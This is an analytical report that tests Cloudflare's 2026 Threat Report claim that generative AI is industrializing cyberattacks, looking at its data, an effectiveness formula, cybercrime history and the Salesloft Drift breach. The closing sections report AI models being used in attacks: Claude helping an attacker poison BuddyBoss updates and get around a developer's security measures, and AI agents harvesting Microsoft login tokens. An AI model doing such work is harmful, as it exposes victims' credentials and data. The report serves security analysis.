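# Cloudflare's 2026 Threat Report and the Claim That Generative AI Is Industrializing Cyberattacks

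## What Cloudflare published and what its data can show

The *2026 Cloudflare Threat Report* is a 59-page survey of cyberattacks by the American internet company Cloudflare (2026), which released it on 3 March 2026 as the first in an annual series. Its central claim is that cyber threats have undergone a "total industrialization", meaning that attacks that used to need a skilled person are now automated and almost anyone can run them at scale. Cloudflare attributes much of this change to generative AI, software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request.

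Cloudflare's main business is handling traffic between websites and their visitors. When someone opens a page on a customer's site, the request first reaches one of Cloudflare's machines, which checks it, drops it if it looks malicious, and otherwise answers it or passes it on. The company also filters email and controls how employees connect to their employers' systems. According to Cloudflare's *Corporate Overview*, the company had more than 332,000 paying customers at the end of 2025, including 38% of the Fortune 500.

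Cloudforce One, Cloudflare's threat research team, wrote the report. The team studies signals from Cloudflare's network, tracks particular groups of attackers and shuts down accounts and domains that those groups use. It also sells threat intelligence, round-the-clock monitoring and help after a breach. Its names for state-backed groups use a different animal for each country: Toad for China, Shrew for Russia, Slug for North Korea and Krill for Iran. FrumpyToad, for instance, is the Chinese group that most other researchers call APT41.

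### How attacks work, and the terms for their parts

Initial access is the first step of a breach, when the attacker gets in. One common way is phishing, which is sending a message that tricks its recipient into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Another is to exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix. An attacker can also log in as an employee, using a password that someone has already stolen.

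Companies guard against stolen passwords with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Attackers get around MFA by stealing access tokens, digital keys that let a program or a logged-in user in without a password. A website creates one kind, called a session token, when a person logs in, so that they don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies a session token can use the account without giving the password or the second proof. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and session tokens from infected computers, supply much of the trade in stolen tokens.

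Once inside, attackers usually try to spread from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same network (lateral movement). They send orders to infected machines through a channel called command and control. Criminals then tend to copy data and demand money for it, often after encrypting the victim's files with ransomware. A state's hackers may do nothing visible for years. Keeping hidden access to a rival's systems in order to disrupt them later is called pre-positioning.

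Much of the report concerns software as a service (SaaS), meaning programs that a company rents and uses over the internet, such as the customer database Salesforce. Companies link these programs through integrations, standing connections that let one online service read or change data in another. Attackers can also use these connections to break in. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches many victims through a supplier, tool or code library that they all trust.

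A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a target with traffic from many machines until the target fails. The attacker needs no access to the target and usually sends the traffic from a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Researchers measure the size of the flood in terabits per second (Tbps).

A large language model (LLM) is generative AI that works with text and code. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps as well as answer questions. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or sound that passes for a real person.

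### The eight findings

Cloudflare opens the report with eight key findings, in this order:

1. Attackers hide their activity inside ordinary cloud services, where it looks like normal business traffic.
2. Chinese state groups, notably Salt Typhoon and Linen Typhoon, are pre-positioning themselves in North American telecommunications, government and IT services.
3. Generative AI makes effective attacks faster and easier to mount, and Cloudflare now rates threats by a "measure of effectiveness", the attacker's gain for the effort spent.
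4. Integrations with more permissions than they need let one compromise spread to many companies, as in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach by an attacker whom Cloudflare calls GRUB1.
5. North Korean operatives use deepfakes and false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies.
6. Some mail servers do not recheck a sender's identity after a message has passed through an outside gateway, so forged mail can arrive looking internal.
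7. Thieves use infostealers such as LummaC2 to take live session tokens, which defeats standard MFA.
8. Botnets such as Aisuru launch floods of up to 31.4 Tbps, which exceed most organizations' capacity and peak too quickly for people to respond by hand.

AI appears in the third, fourth and fifth of the eight. In the fourth, Cloudflare warns that attackers can use AI to exploit an integration. The other five describe stolen tokens, misconfigured mail, hijacked devices and long-term spying, and Cloudflare explains them without referring to AI.

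### How the claim grew in the retelling

Cloudflare released a shorter blog post and press release with the report, and both moved AI from third place to first. The blog post, *Introducing the 2026 Cloudflare Threat Report*, restated the eight findings and announced an upgrade to the company's threat intelligence product (Cloudflare, 2026). The press release described a "fundamental rewiring of the modern cyberattack" and said attackers were launching floods of unprecedented size, using AI to exploit vulnerabilities, and going after old weak spots such as email (Cloudflare, 2026). Its headline was about a shift from "breaking in" to "logging in", which concerns identity rather than any of those three activities in particular.

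Cloudflare had also used the "rewiring" metaphor before. In a December 2025 press release on the year's internet trends, Cloudflare (2025) quoted its chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that the internet was being "fundamentally rewired". Prince was talking about the business model of online publishing as well as AI and attackers.

The report itself makes the stronger theoretical claim in its section on language models, where Cloudflare calls AI "the driver of a new paradigm" and more than an added tool. But the passage is partly a forecast for 2026, predicting that attackers will increasingly work through automated systems. In the executive summary, Cloudflare says that AI and the growing tangle of connections between SaaS products together give attackers a "force multiplier".

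The press release made a stronger claim about skill than the report did. Cloudflare's third finding in the report is that generative AI "significantly lowers the barrier to entry", but Cloudflare wrote in a press release heading that AI "erases" the technical barrier. The executive summary also describes the barrier as vanishing, but as part of industrialization in general. So some of the exaggeration came from Cloudflare itself, before journalists covered the report.

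TechRadar's *The total industrialization of cyber threats* went further than Cloudflare. It called generative AI "the driving force" behind the changes in cyber threats and treated DDoS floods and email scams as secondary. It also attributed the phrase "first-ever AI-based attack" to Cloudflare, as a description of the breach in which an attacker used AI to find valuable data. The phrase does not appear in Cloudflare's report, press release or blog post. The press release described the breach as among "the most impactful supply chain attacks seen", which is a claim about damage and not about being the first of its kind. Using AI to locate data also falls well short of AI carrying out an attack.

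Other coverage varied in how much it emphasized AI. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *AI and Deepfakes Supercharge Sophisticated Cyber-Attacks, Says Cloudflare*, also put AI first. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare warns AI and SaaS integrations are fueling industrial-scale cybercrime* (2026) stayed closer to the report's own balance. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* led with stolen sessions, but it misreported the share of human logins that use already compromised credentials as 46%. Cloudflare's figure is 63%, and the 46% in its report is the share of emails that failed a check on their sender.

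### What Cloudflare can see

Cloudflare's main asset is the size of its network, but the report describes that size in two different ways. On one page, the network protects "approximately 20% of the web"; on the next, Cloudflare processes "over 20% of the world's Internet traffic". These are different quantities, since one video service can move more data than thousands of small online shops. Cloudflare uses the first version elsewhere, including in Voci's *Cyber Threat Landscape*, a set of slides from its government relations staff, which puts the figure at about 20% of the web.

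The second large number is the 230 billion threats that Cloudflare blocks on an average day, or about 2.7 million a second. (Voci gives 227 billion and SiliconANGLE 234 billion, which is roughly what one would expect of a moving average.) The report does not define "threat", but any blocked threat is an attempt that failed. A bot that tries a million stolen passwords on a login page may add a million to the count, while someone who steals a company's whole customer database with a single valid login adds nothing, because no filter blocks that login. The count can also rise for reasons that have little to do with attackers, such as new customers or a stricter filter. It is a fair measure of how much hostile traffic hits the network, but a poor measure of how often attacks cause harm.

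This matters more for some findings than for others. Denial-of-service floods are easy to see in traffic, and Cloudflare's business includes absorbing them, so its data on them is as good as any available. But an attacker who logs in with a stolen token looks like an employee. If attackers really are shifting from breaking in to logging in, traffic counts will miss a larger share of attacks.

Attackers' use of AI is even harder to detect from network traffic. A request contains an address, technical headers and content, none of which shows who or what wrote it. A phishing email travels the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, and an exploit consists of the same bytes whoever worked it out. Polished prose or a sudden jump in volume may raise suspicion, but good writers and ordinary scripts produce those too. Firmer evidence has to come from an AI company's records of what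 its users asked for, malware that contacts a model while it runs, files from an attacker's own computer, or traces of live rendering in a deepfake video.

The report's traffic figures do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not. Neither do its email figures, which cover 450 million emails that Cloudflare's email product screened over an unstated period. The email figures show which warning signs the product found most often, with links ranked first, and how many messages failed identity checks, but they cannot show how many messages an AI model wrote.

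The report's evidence on AI comes from investigations and case studies. Cloudforce One followed GRUB1 and tracked North Korea's job applicants, and Cloudflare's engineers used an AI coding tool to find a serious flaw in the tool itself. Such cases can establish that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. Cloudflare does not explain how it chose them.

The report's one full account of a client's incident is a useful warning about insiders, but it describes no use of AI by the attacker and has little to do with industrialization. A trusted employee with a grievance used legitimate access to copy source code and client data during working hours over several weeks, then tried to extort the company. The investigators belittled the attacker's skill in internal messages. The next ransom email was defensive and echoed their remarks, which narrowed the suspects to people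 who could read certain logs. A comparison of the ransom notes with the tone of staff messages pointed to one employee, whom police intercepted on the way out of the country.

The report also gives readers little to check. It has no methods section and only six endnotes, most of them links to news stories and other companies' pages. It gives no data or reference for one of its boldest statements about AI, that generative AI has cut ransomware timelines "from days to minutes".

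Despite the "2026" in its title, the report takes nearly all its evidence from 2025, with a few items from the first weeks of 2026. Most of its statements about 2026 are predictions. Cloudflare usually marks these with words such as "expect" and "anticipate", but often puts them in the present tense in the key findings.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the report's conclusions. The report recommends automatic flood defences at the edge of the network, AI-first email security, and controls on what employees type into chatbots, all of which Cloudflare sells. Two pages after the recommendations, a product page promises customers a 227% return over three years. Cloudflare expected revenue of almost $2.8 billion for 2026, and its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing for investors, lists reduced spending on network security among the risks to the business. This interest doesn't make the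 findings false, and some of the advice, such as trimming the permissions of integrations, requires no purchase from Cloudflare. But Cloudflare has little reason to publish a report saying that the threat is about the same as last year, so the report's descriptions of the threat deserve less trust than its measurements.

### The Verizon breach report as a comparison

The best outside check is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the nineteenth edition of the American telecommunications company's annual study. Verizon counts attacks that worked, while Cloudflare counts mostly attempts. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, at organizations in 145 countries. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in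 which an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. A DDoS attack is therefore usually an incident but not a breach, because it makes a service unavailable without taking data.

The records come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers, forensic firms and security companies, and from Verizon's own investigations and public disclosures. Verizon's analysts describe every case using the same set of terms for the attacker, the action, the affected system and the harm. They keep an incident only if at least seven details are known, with exceptions for DDoS attacks and confirmed breaches. Cloudflare is not a listed contributor, so the two reports rest on largely separate evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is listed, so Verizon may be able to see what attackers ask an AI system to do, which network traffic does not show.

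Verizon's analysts acknowledge that their data is a sample of convenience. Many breaches go unreported or undiscovered, public breaches are more likely to be included than secret ones, and ransomware may be overrepresented because cases are easy to find. The stated margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points either way, accounts only for chance, not for these biases. The record number of breaches does not show that the year was worse, because Verizon added contributors and collected far more material in bulk from public extortion campaigns.

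Ransomware figured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset. As the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix, that figure covers only attacks that succeeded, were noticed and reached the dataset, so it is not an organization's chance of suffering ransomware. It leaves out failed and blocked attacks, which make up most of what Cloudflare counts. Verizon and many of its contributors also sell security services, but Verizon publishes its method, so readers can see where the numbers might be biased.

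Verizon's cases run from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, so they include the GRUB1 breach of August 2025 but not the record 31.4 Tbps flood, which came in November. Neither the comparison nor Cloudflare's report covers the AI systems that changed the discussion in 2026. Verizon's 19 May announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), notes that its data predate the latest frontier models. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* names the one that mattered most to security teams, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was released after Verizon had gathered its data.

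## What industrialization means and how the report measures it

Cloudflare's yardstick for industrialization is the measure of effectiveness (MOE), which it calls the primary metric for risk in 2026. Security teams have long ranked attackers by sophistication, meaning how elegant their code is or how novel the flaws they exploit are. Cloudflare wants them to look instead at how much attackers get for their effort. Its example is an attacker who could spend millions on a custom exploit but instead pays for a cheap generative AI subscription and uses it to collect passwords from thousands of targets.

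### The measure as a formula

Cloudflare defines MOE as "the ratio of attacker effort to operational outcome", so an attack that does great damage with little effort should score low. But Cloudflare describes a "high-MOE" attack as one that causes the most disruption for the least effort, and in its blog post it urges defenders to drive attackers' MOE to zero, which by this definition would mean making attacks effortless. The measure makes sense only as outcome divided by effort.

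Cloudflare does not write it as a formula, but a simple version would be:

MOE = (p × G × N) / (F + c × N)

p is the chance that an attack on one target succeeds, G is the attacker's gain from each success, and N is the number of targets. F is the fixed cost of mounting the attack, such as the price of a tool, and c is the extra cost of each target. If gains and costs are both in dollars, an MOE above 1 means a profit and below 1 means a loss.

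In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the security researcher Cormac Herley sets essentially the same condition for any attacker seeking money: the average gain must exceed the average cost. The average must include failed attacks, and the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into cash.

As the number of targets grows, the fixed cost matters less and MOE approaches p × G / c, so the cost per target determines whether a large campaign is profitable. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam. Most types of attack are not scalable. Spear-phishing, which is phishing that uses information about a particular victim, takes fresh work for every target, so attacking more people doesn't make it more profitable.

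The formula also shows that defenders don't need to reduce MOE to zero, because a thief has reason to stop once it falls below 1. State espionage has no such threshold, because nobody can put a dollar value on years of hidden access to a telephone network.

Cloudflare gives no measured MOE for any attack, and no estimates of p or c that readers could use to calculate one. It still asserts in the blog post that MOE drives all eight trends it lists. Without numbers, "high-MOE" is only a judgement that an attack looks effective and takes little effort. Cloudflare also describes MOE as measuring how quickly an attacker gets from initial access to stealing data, which is a different quantity.

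Even a measured MOE would be a poor guide to risk, because a ratio doesn't reflect the size of the theft. A theft that costs $100 to carry out and brings in $10,000 has an MOE of 100. One that costs $10 million and brings in $500 million has an MOE of 50 but does far more harm.

### A worked example

Two prices in Cloudflare's report can go into the formula. RaccoonO365, a phishing service that Microsoft and Cloudflare disrupted in September 2025, charged $355 for 30 days. The median sum that fraudsters tried to steal, in the payment frauds Cloudflare's analysts identified that year, was $48,950. Suppose that a subscriber uses the service to get into a company's email and then sends one of its customers a false invoice for the median sum. The subscriber breaks even if the chance of one such theft in a month is:

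$355 / $48,950 ≈ 0.7%

One theft for about every 138 months of subscription, or eleven and a half years, would cover the fee. Microsoft reported that a subscriber could enter up to 9,000 email addresses a day. At that rate, a subscriber would break even with one theft for every 37 million addresses.

The subscription fee is probably a small part of what a theft costs. If it were the whole cost, almost everyone with criminal inclinations would subscribe. Microsoft's *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365* estimates that the service sold 100 to 200 subscriptions, from a Telegram group of more than 850 members. Even if that is an underestimate, as Microsoft thinks likely, few people subscribed. Herley makes the general argument that if an attack cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously and use up each profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared.

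Laundering is one of the missing costs. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on money mules, people who accept stolen money into their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits theft from bank accounts more than the supply of passwords does.

The example also leaves out the labour of reading the stolen mail, finding a payment that is due and writing a believable invoice, as well as the risk of arrest. Microsoft's investigators bought a RaccoonO365 kit for about $400 in bitcoin and traced their payment to an exchange in Nigeria, where police later arrested several people, including the suspected ringleader. Finally, the $48,950 is what fraudsters asked for, and successful ones may receive much less.

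These omissions can change the answer a great deal. If launderers keep half the money and the subscriber's time is worth $2,000 a month, the break-even chance rises from 0.7% to almost 10%. Both assumptions are invented, but the example shows that the price of a tool is a poor guide to whether a crime is profitable.

### Which terms AI could change

Generative AI could affect every term in the formula, but a lower cost per target would probably matter most. If a fraud succeeds once in 2,000 tries, for the same $48,950, the average gain is about $24 per target. If the research and writing for each target cost $50, the fraudster loses money however many people receive the message. If a language model can do that work for $1, the same fraud brings in about 24 times what it costs, so an attack that used to need individual attention becomes scalable.

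Cloudflare predicts this change for two kinds of fraud. It expects criminals to use generative tools to insert themselves into thousands of business email conversations at once. It also expects chatbot personas to let one operator court hundreds of victims in investment scams. Cloudflare offers no cases of either at that scale.

AI could also help attackers with the difficult task of choosing targets. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. A model that can read large amounts of stolen email cheaply might find such signs.

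The fixed cost could also fall if a model writes malicious code or explains an unfamiliar system to an attacker who would otherwise have to study or pay an expert. This is what Cloudflare means by a lower barrier to entry. A lower barrier could increase the number of attackers, which the formula leaves out because it describes a single campaign. Total harm could therefore rise even if no individual attack became more profitable.

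If a shortage of money mules limits how much attackers can cash out, stealing more passwords earns them little extra. Their chance of success also depends on defenders. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines mathematically what happens if automated attackers become clever enough to make each attempt different. Today a mass attack on a given target usually succeeds or fails as a whole because the attempts are so alike. Varying them would make the number of attempts matter more. But Lohn finds that small improvements in the number or quality of defences can offset very large increases in scale, because the effects of layered defences multiply. An extra layer that independently stops nine attempts in ten cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts.

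### Four meanings of "industrialization"

Cloudflare applies the word "industrialization" to phishing services, password-stealing malware, North Korean job fraud, traffic floods and the GRUB1 breach. This usage combines at least four changes: the division of labour among specialists, the renting of tools, automation, and generative AI. In its chapter on cybercrime, Cloudflare describes individual hackers giving way to professional "factories", yet it presents GRUB1 as proof that an unsophisticated individual can now carry out a major breach. Both can be true if individuals rent what the factories make, but then the rental market may explain their reach better than AI does.

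The division of labour is at least two decades old. Moore, Clayton and Anderson (2009), in *The Economics of Online Crime*, date online crime as a serious industry to about 2004. Before that, a typical card fraudster worked alone, copying customers' cards while working in a shop and taking cash from machines at night. By 2009 one criminal collected the card details, a broker bought and resold them, and a specialist "cashier" emptied the accounts and laundered the money. Moore and colleagues compared this to Adam Smith's pin factory, where workers who each did one step made far more pins than they could have made separately. They wrote about the "industrialization of online wickedness" 17 years before Cloudflare's report.

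Later research found the chain getting longer. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, traced what it took to sell a fake designer handbag through spam on Twitter. The spammer bought fake accounts from one group, which paid others to disguise its internet addresses, solve the puzzles meant to keep out bots, and get past phone verification. Other suppliers provided the web hosting, processed the card payment and delivered the bag. The trade depends on trust between strangers. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of services on a Russian-language forum that hide malware from security software, attributes much of that trust to the forum's rules, which let a developer sell to malware operators without knowing them.

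Renting grew out of this specialization. Moore and colleagues described "botnet herders" who hired out hijacked computers to spammers and other criminals, and in 2004 police arrested three Russians who had extorted money from bookmakers by threatening to flood their websites. According to Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, sellers of tools became providers of services because the tools were hard to use. A second market grew up in helping customers run them, and eventually it paid better to sell the tool and the help together. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, reports that criminals began offering the Zeus malware as a service after its source code leaked and selling copies stopped being profitable.

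Collier and colleagues wrote in 2020 that cybercrime "has itself become industrialised", but they meant something much less dramatic than Cloudflare does. Customers who rent a cybercrime service may need no technical skill, but someone has to keep the servers running and answer complaints. They found that this work was so tedious that the people running the services burned out and shut them down.

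How much of cybercrime runs on rented services is less certain. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two studies, one of eight dark-web markets over six years and one of a large hacking forum over 11 years, that found only a limited number of such services on offer. Criminals may trade elsewhere, or hire ordinary IT workers for tasks that don't look criminal. Either way, rented tools lowered the skill barrier long before language models could write a phishing email. It is also unclear whether prices have collapsed since then. RaccoonO365's subscribers paid at least $100,000 and stole at least 5,000 logins, or roughly $20 per login. In 2008, sellers advertised bank logins at $10 to $100 each. The comparison is loose because RaccoonO365's subscribers stole logins for work email rather than bank accounts, but it doesn't suggest that the barrier has disappeared.

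Automation goes back even further. The first network worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, appeared in the late 1980s. In 2008, researchers who had infiltrated a large botnet counted 28 sales from 350 million spam emails advertising medicines. A business can survive on such a low response rate only if each message costs almost nothing to send, and ordinary software had already made that possible.

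That leaves generative AI as the one new element, but RaccoonO365 shows how easily AI can be credited with the other three. The service had specialists, subscriptions and automated mailing, and criminals had been using it to steal logins since July 2024. Microsoft mentions an AI feature only as something the group had "most recently" begun to advertise, shortly before the takedown, and most of what made the service industrial was in place by then.

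AI could still change how cybercrime is organized, possibly by reducing the specialization typical of a factory. Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical scenario in which AI agents provide a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that lets one person work without many of the specialists. They conclude from forum discussions that AI has so far intensified the existing service economy without breaking it up.

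### Three questions for each attack

Because these four changes overlap, an attack can be cheap, automated and widespread without AI having much to do with it. Three questions help to separate them:

1. **Did the attacker use AI?** Network traffic rarely settles this, so the answer depends on direct evidence such as an AI company's records.
2. **Did AI make the difference?** An attacker may use a model for a step that a search engine or an existing tool would have handled nearly as well. To matter, AI has to have changed a term in the formula enough that the attack would otherwise have failed, cost much more or reached far fewer victims.
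3. **Did AI raise the total number of attacks, or the harm they do?** Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, analyse cybercrimes as start-up businesses, which face obstacles to expansion and eventual limits to growth. Criminals compete for the same victims, hijacked machines and launderers, so an attack that uses AI may simply take the place of one that would have happened anyway. Individual cases can't settle this. It takes counts of attacks and losses from before and after criminals adopted AI, collected in the same way throughout.

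## The supply-chain breach at the centre of the report

Cloudflare's main evidence that AI is industrializing cyberattacks is a breach at Salesloft, an American company that makes software for sales teams. In August 2025 an attacker used Salesloft's connections to its customers to copy data from their Salesforce databases. Cloudflare calls the attacker GRUB1, and Google calls it UNC6395. Cloudflare says that GRUB1 used generative AI to navigate Salesforce, and that the case shows "unsophisticated, individual actors can now execute high-impact breaches".

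### How one integration can expose hundreds of companies

The breach ran through Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift has a connector that copies what visitors tell it into the company's Salesforce database (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Someone at the company approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues Drift an access token under the OAuth standard. Drift then sends the token with its requests for data, and Salesforce answers them while the token is valid.

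Anyone who steals such a token can bypass both the password and MFA. The attacker also took refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). Programs use these to get a new access token when the old one expires, so a thief can keep getting in until someone revokes them.

Drift held tokens for every company that had connected it, so breaking into Drift gave access to all of their databases, while breaking into one of the companies would have given access to only one. In the formula for the measure of effectiveness, the fixed effort of such an attack may be high, but even without AI, each further victim takes almost no extra effort and has a chance of success close to 1.

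### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate, and published a summary of the findings in its *Trust Center*. The earliest suspicious activity dates from 22 March 2025. Between March and June the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store their source code, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The attacker also looked for secrets, meaning the passwords and keys that programmers sometimes leave in code. Cloudflare says GRUB1 did this with tools such as TruffleHog, a free program that scans code and its past versions for anything that looks like a key.

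From there the attacker got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not said how the attacker entered its GitHub account, the first step in the breach. Salesloft also left this out of the summary it published after Mandiant finished its work.

Google's investigators dated the thefts from customers to between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting large amounts of data, the attacker searched it for passwords and cloud service keys that could give access to other systems. The attacker also used tokens from a separate Drift email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

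The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, a count of exposed companies whether or not a theft was confirmed. The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true figure is probably in between, since companies rarely volunteer that they have been breached.

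### The theft from Cloudflare

Cloudflare was one of the victims. It used Drift on its website and Salesforce to handle customer support. In a post on 2 September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) apologized to its customers and published a log of what GRUB1 had done, timed to the second. In outline (times in UTC):

| Date | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | 11:51 | GRUB1 uses TruffleHog to check whether a Cloudflare access token works. The check fails. |
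| 12 August | 22:14 | GRUB1 enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential and lists the types of record in it. |
| 13 August | 19:33 | GRUB1 looks up how support cases are structured and retrieves a first batch of data. |
| 14 August | 00:17 to 11:09 | GRUB1 counts accounts, contacts and users, studies how staff handle cases, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows. |
| 16 August | 19:28 | GRUB1 counts the support cases. |
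| 17 August | 11:11 to 11:15 | GRUB1 switches to a new server, exports the text of the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, and deletes the export job. |
| 20 August | | Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers. |
| 23 August | | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare. |

Support cases are valuable to thieves because customers asking for help may include log files, passwords or access tokens. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity linked to them. It could not replace other companies' passwords and keys, so it told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

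The failed check on 9 August may be an example of how such thefts spread. Cloudflare doesn't know where GRUB1 got that token, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer whose data GRUB1 had already stolen.

Cloudflare learned of the theft from its suppliers six days after the export, then reconstructed the events from the logs that remained.

### Did GRUB1 use AI?

Cloudflare claims in its 2026 report that GRUB1 used AI "to pinpoint specific database tables" with the most valuable information, and did so "just moments before" getting into live systems. According to Cloudflare, language models made up for the attacker's lack of Salesforce knowledge and allowed data theft "with surgical precision".

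The 2025 post doesn't mention any use of AI by the attacker, and neither do Larsen and colleagues or the Mandiant findings that Salesloft published. This is weak evidence against the claim, because those accounts were meant to help victims search their own logs, and a Salesforce log wouldn't show that an attacker had consulted a chatbot. Cloudflare may also have learned more after September. It promised an in-depth analysis of GRUB1's methods "in the weeks ahead", but there is no sign that one appeared. The threat reports featured on its *Cloudforce One* page are about other subjects, such as the Aisuru botnet and RaccoonO365. The phrase "just moments before" suggests that Cloudflare saw some timed record of the attacker's activity outside Salesforce, but it has not said what that record was.

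The log can still help show how much AI would have mattered at Cloudflare. GRUB1 exported the cases more than four and a half days after entering the account. If a model had already picked out the valuable tables, most of the exploration in between would have been unnecessary. The main tables GRUB1 looked at (cases, accounts, contacts and users) are also standard in Salesforce, which documents them publicly.

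GRUB1 seems to have relied heavily on prepared scripts. On 13 August it made its first large request for data only nine seconds after logging in. One of its programs connected to Salesforce under the name "Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a tool for collecting data from many organizations. One of the sample requests that Larsen and colleagues published is almost identical to one in Cloudflare's log, with the same 20 fields in the same order. Unless Google took its example from Cloudflare's records, GRUB1 was sending the same request to more than one company.

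One entry fits Cloudflare's account better. On 14 August GRUB1 examined a table whose name marks it as custom-made, so a standard script would not have included it. Either a person or a language model had to notice it in the list and decide that it was worth examining.

GRUB1 copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases wholesale, and Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker looked for secrets only after taking the data, so "surgical precision" is a poor description of the theft itself. The export was fast because Salesforce has a feature for moving large amounts of data.

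So the only evidence that GRUB1 used AI is Cloudflare's own claim. If GRUB1 did use it, AI may have helped the group learn Salesforce or write the scripts faster, but the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. The stolen tokens gave GRUB1 its access, and an attacker who could spend months in a supplier's systems could presumably have learned Salesforce from its documentation.

Cloudflare's description of the attacker also changed. In 2025 it called GRUB1 an "advanced threat actor" and the breach "sophisticated". Six months later it used the same breach to show what unsophisticated individuals can do, without mentioning the earlier description or explaining the change. Cloudflare had a reason to make the attacker sound formidable when it was apologizing for the loss of its customers' data, but its later argument that skill no longer matters gave it a reason to make the same attacker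 sound unskilled.

The evidence doesn't fully support either version. Most of the techniques were familiar, and TruffleHog is free. But the attacker showed patience and some competence, working through a code repository, a cloud system and then many Salesforce accounts over about five months, hiding behind the anonymizing network Tor, and trying to erase the traces of the export. There is also no public evidence that GRUB1 was one person. The "UNC" in Google's name for the attacker stands for "uncategorized", Google's label for activity it hasn't tied to a known group.

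The 2026 report's passage on GRUB1 also omits that Cloudflare was a victim, as does Cloudflare's press release. A reader could easily think that Cloudforce One had investigated a breach at other companies. The omission matters because Cloudflare's log is the most detailed public record of the attack, and readers who don't know about it can't compare it with the claim about AI.

### Supply-chain attacks with better evidence of AI

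An attack on BuddyBoss in March 2026 is a much clearer example. BuddyBoss sells software for running online courses and communities on WordPress websites. It has about 50,000 customers, 27,000 of whom use the affected products, according to TechRadar's *This Premium WordPress plugin and theme have been compromised*.

The attacker stole a private key that protected BuddyBoss's update server, according to Compare the Cloud's *Hundreds of WordPress Sites Compromised After Attacker Poisons BuddyBoss Plugin Updates*. The attacker then used Anthropic's Claude to help write tampered versions of two products and work out how to publish them as official updates. Websites that installed the updates sent their passwords and databases to the attacker. Security Boulevard's *BuddyBoss Platform Compromised as Hundreds of Websites Are Hacked* (2026) cites a count of 309 victims by the news site Cybernews,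 while Cimpanu's security newsletter *New Cambodian law will put scam compound operators in prison for life* (2026) puts the number at almost 250.

Investigators know about Claude's part because the attacker left a server open to the internet. It held stolen passwords, lists of hacked sites and a transcript of the attacker's conversation with Claude. Cimpanu reports that in the recovered prompts, the attacker told Claude to use compromised credentials to get around the developer's security measures and upload the tampered package. This kind of direct evidence is missing for GRUB1.

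It also makes BuddyBoss a better example of the inexperienced attacker Cloudflare describes, although someone careless with a server may still be able to write malicious code. Claude wrote and delivered the update, but the attacker still needed the stolen key to reach customers through a trusted route. The case also shows why AI use is hard to count, since a more careful attacker would have left no transcript.

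The strongest evidence comes from the records of the AI company Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a SaaS provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

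In another case, an attacker got into a SaaS vendor through a flaw in its website and took data from thousands of its customers. The attacker used Claude to help understand the vendor's login and programming interfaces, create high-privilege tokens, and build tools for exporting many customers' data at once. This closely resembles what Cloudflare says GRUB1 did, but in this case Anthropic could see what the attacker had asked Claude to do.

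Outsiders can't check these accounts, because Anthropic doesn't name the suppliers. It also describes its cases as the most notable ones it found, not as typical. Even so, they are good evidence that AI-assisted navigation is more than a marketing idea and that attackers were using it by mid-2026, whether or not GRUB1 did so in 2025.

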